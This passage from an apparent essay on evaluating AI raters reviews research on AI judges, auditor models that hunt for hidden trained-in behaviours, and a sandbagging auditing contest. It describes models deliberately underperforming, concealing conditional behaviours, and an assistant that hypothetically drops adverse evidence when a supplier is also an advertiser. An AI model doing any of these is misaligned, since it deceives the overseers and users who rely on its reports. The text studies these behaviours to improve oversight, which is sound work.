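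A rater that finds the bulletin may still give it no weight. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) covers AI judges that chose a side on claims with substantial evidence both ways, though their instructions also allowed them to choose neither. In one test, the judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before ruling on it. In most cases where they chose a side despite mixed evidence, they had listed evidence against their own verdict. Two open-weight models did so less often, in 27 of 58 and 13 of 37 cases. A rater should therefore have to state how each adverse record affects the score, and be free to answer "unresolved".

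Some evidence suggests that AI judges that do their own checking are not consistently more accurate. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares five judges that carry out checks, such as searching or running code, with three that only reason about the material they receive, using standard sets of paired answers. On RM-Bench, the best checking judge scored 83.7 percent and the best non-checking judge 73.9, but the other four checking judges scored between 50.2 and 66.9, below all three non-checking judges. On JudgeBench, the best checking judge scored 66.7 percent, one point behind the best non-checking judge.

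These results provide little evidence about raters in the shop's situation. The judges used different underlying models, and You and colleagues combined published scores with their own reruns. The tests also have the judge choose the better of two answers, which it can often do from the answers alone. You and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison only partly captures the search for evidence, and they call for tests that measure that search directly. They also warn that a judge may check the wrong claim or misread a result and still reach a verdict that appears well supported.

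Xu and colleagues' results are a better indication of what a judge can learn from a full record. The share of tasks the coding agents solved stayed within 0.4 percentage points of their result without memory, so the notes appeared to make no difference. The study's judge found 714 notes that the agents had acted on, of which 421 helped and 16 did harm. Of the runs in which a note helped, 23.2 percent still failed. But the judge couldn't determine the effect of 213 notes, even with the complete log and the correct solution to each task. It also knew what to ask about each note, whereas a rater looking for an unknown omission doesn't know what to ask.

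### Searching without a target

Some investigators of AI models have worked without knowing what they were looking for. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an auditor model tries to identify a hidden behaviour that someone may have trained into another model. The auditor sees the other model's answers to a set of questions, each asked in a separate conversation. It is told that many such behaviours appear only in particular kinds of task, so these answers can't reveal them. A rater's standard questions have the same limitation, because an assistant that drops evidence only when a supplier is also an advertiser could answer all of them correctly.

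The auditor's instructions also tell it to commit to the most likely behaviour "even if the evidence is weak". That makes sense when the aim is to measure how much the answers reveal. A rater that did the same would accuse honest assistants, and training on its scores would then punish them.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team prepared ten models and another had to identify which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. With only ten models and one team of investigators, the researchers couldn't estimate how often such an investigation succeeds. Several techniques looked promising, but the researchers tried them only after the contest, when they knew which models were sandbagging. They warn that these results are not strong evidence that the techniques would have worked without that knowledge.

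The 71 percent in the toaster example has this weakness too, because whoever drew up the shortlist of public bodies, failed runs and messages already knew about the fire service's bulletin. To test the procedure fairly, one person would plant an adverse record in the log, and the rater would choose its questions and shortlist without any hint of what the record was. Some logs should contain no adverse record, so that the test also shows how often the rater accuses an assistant that left nothing out.
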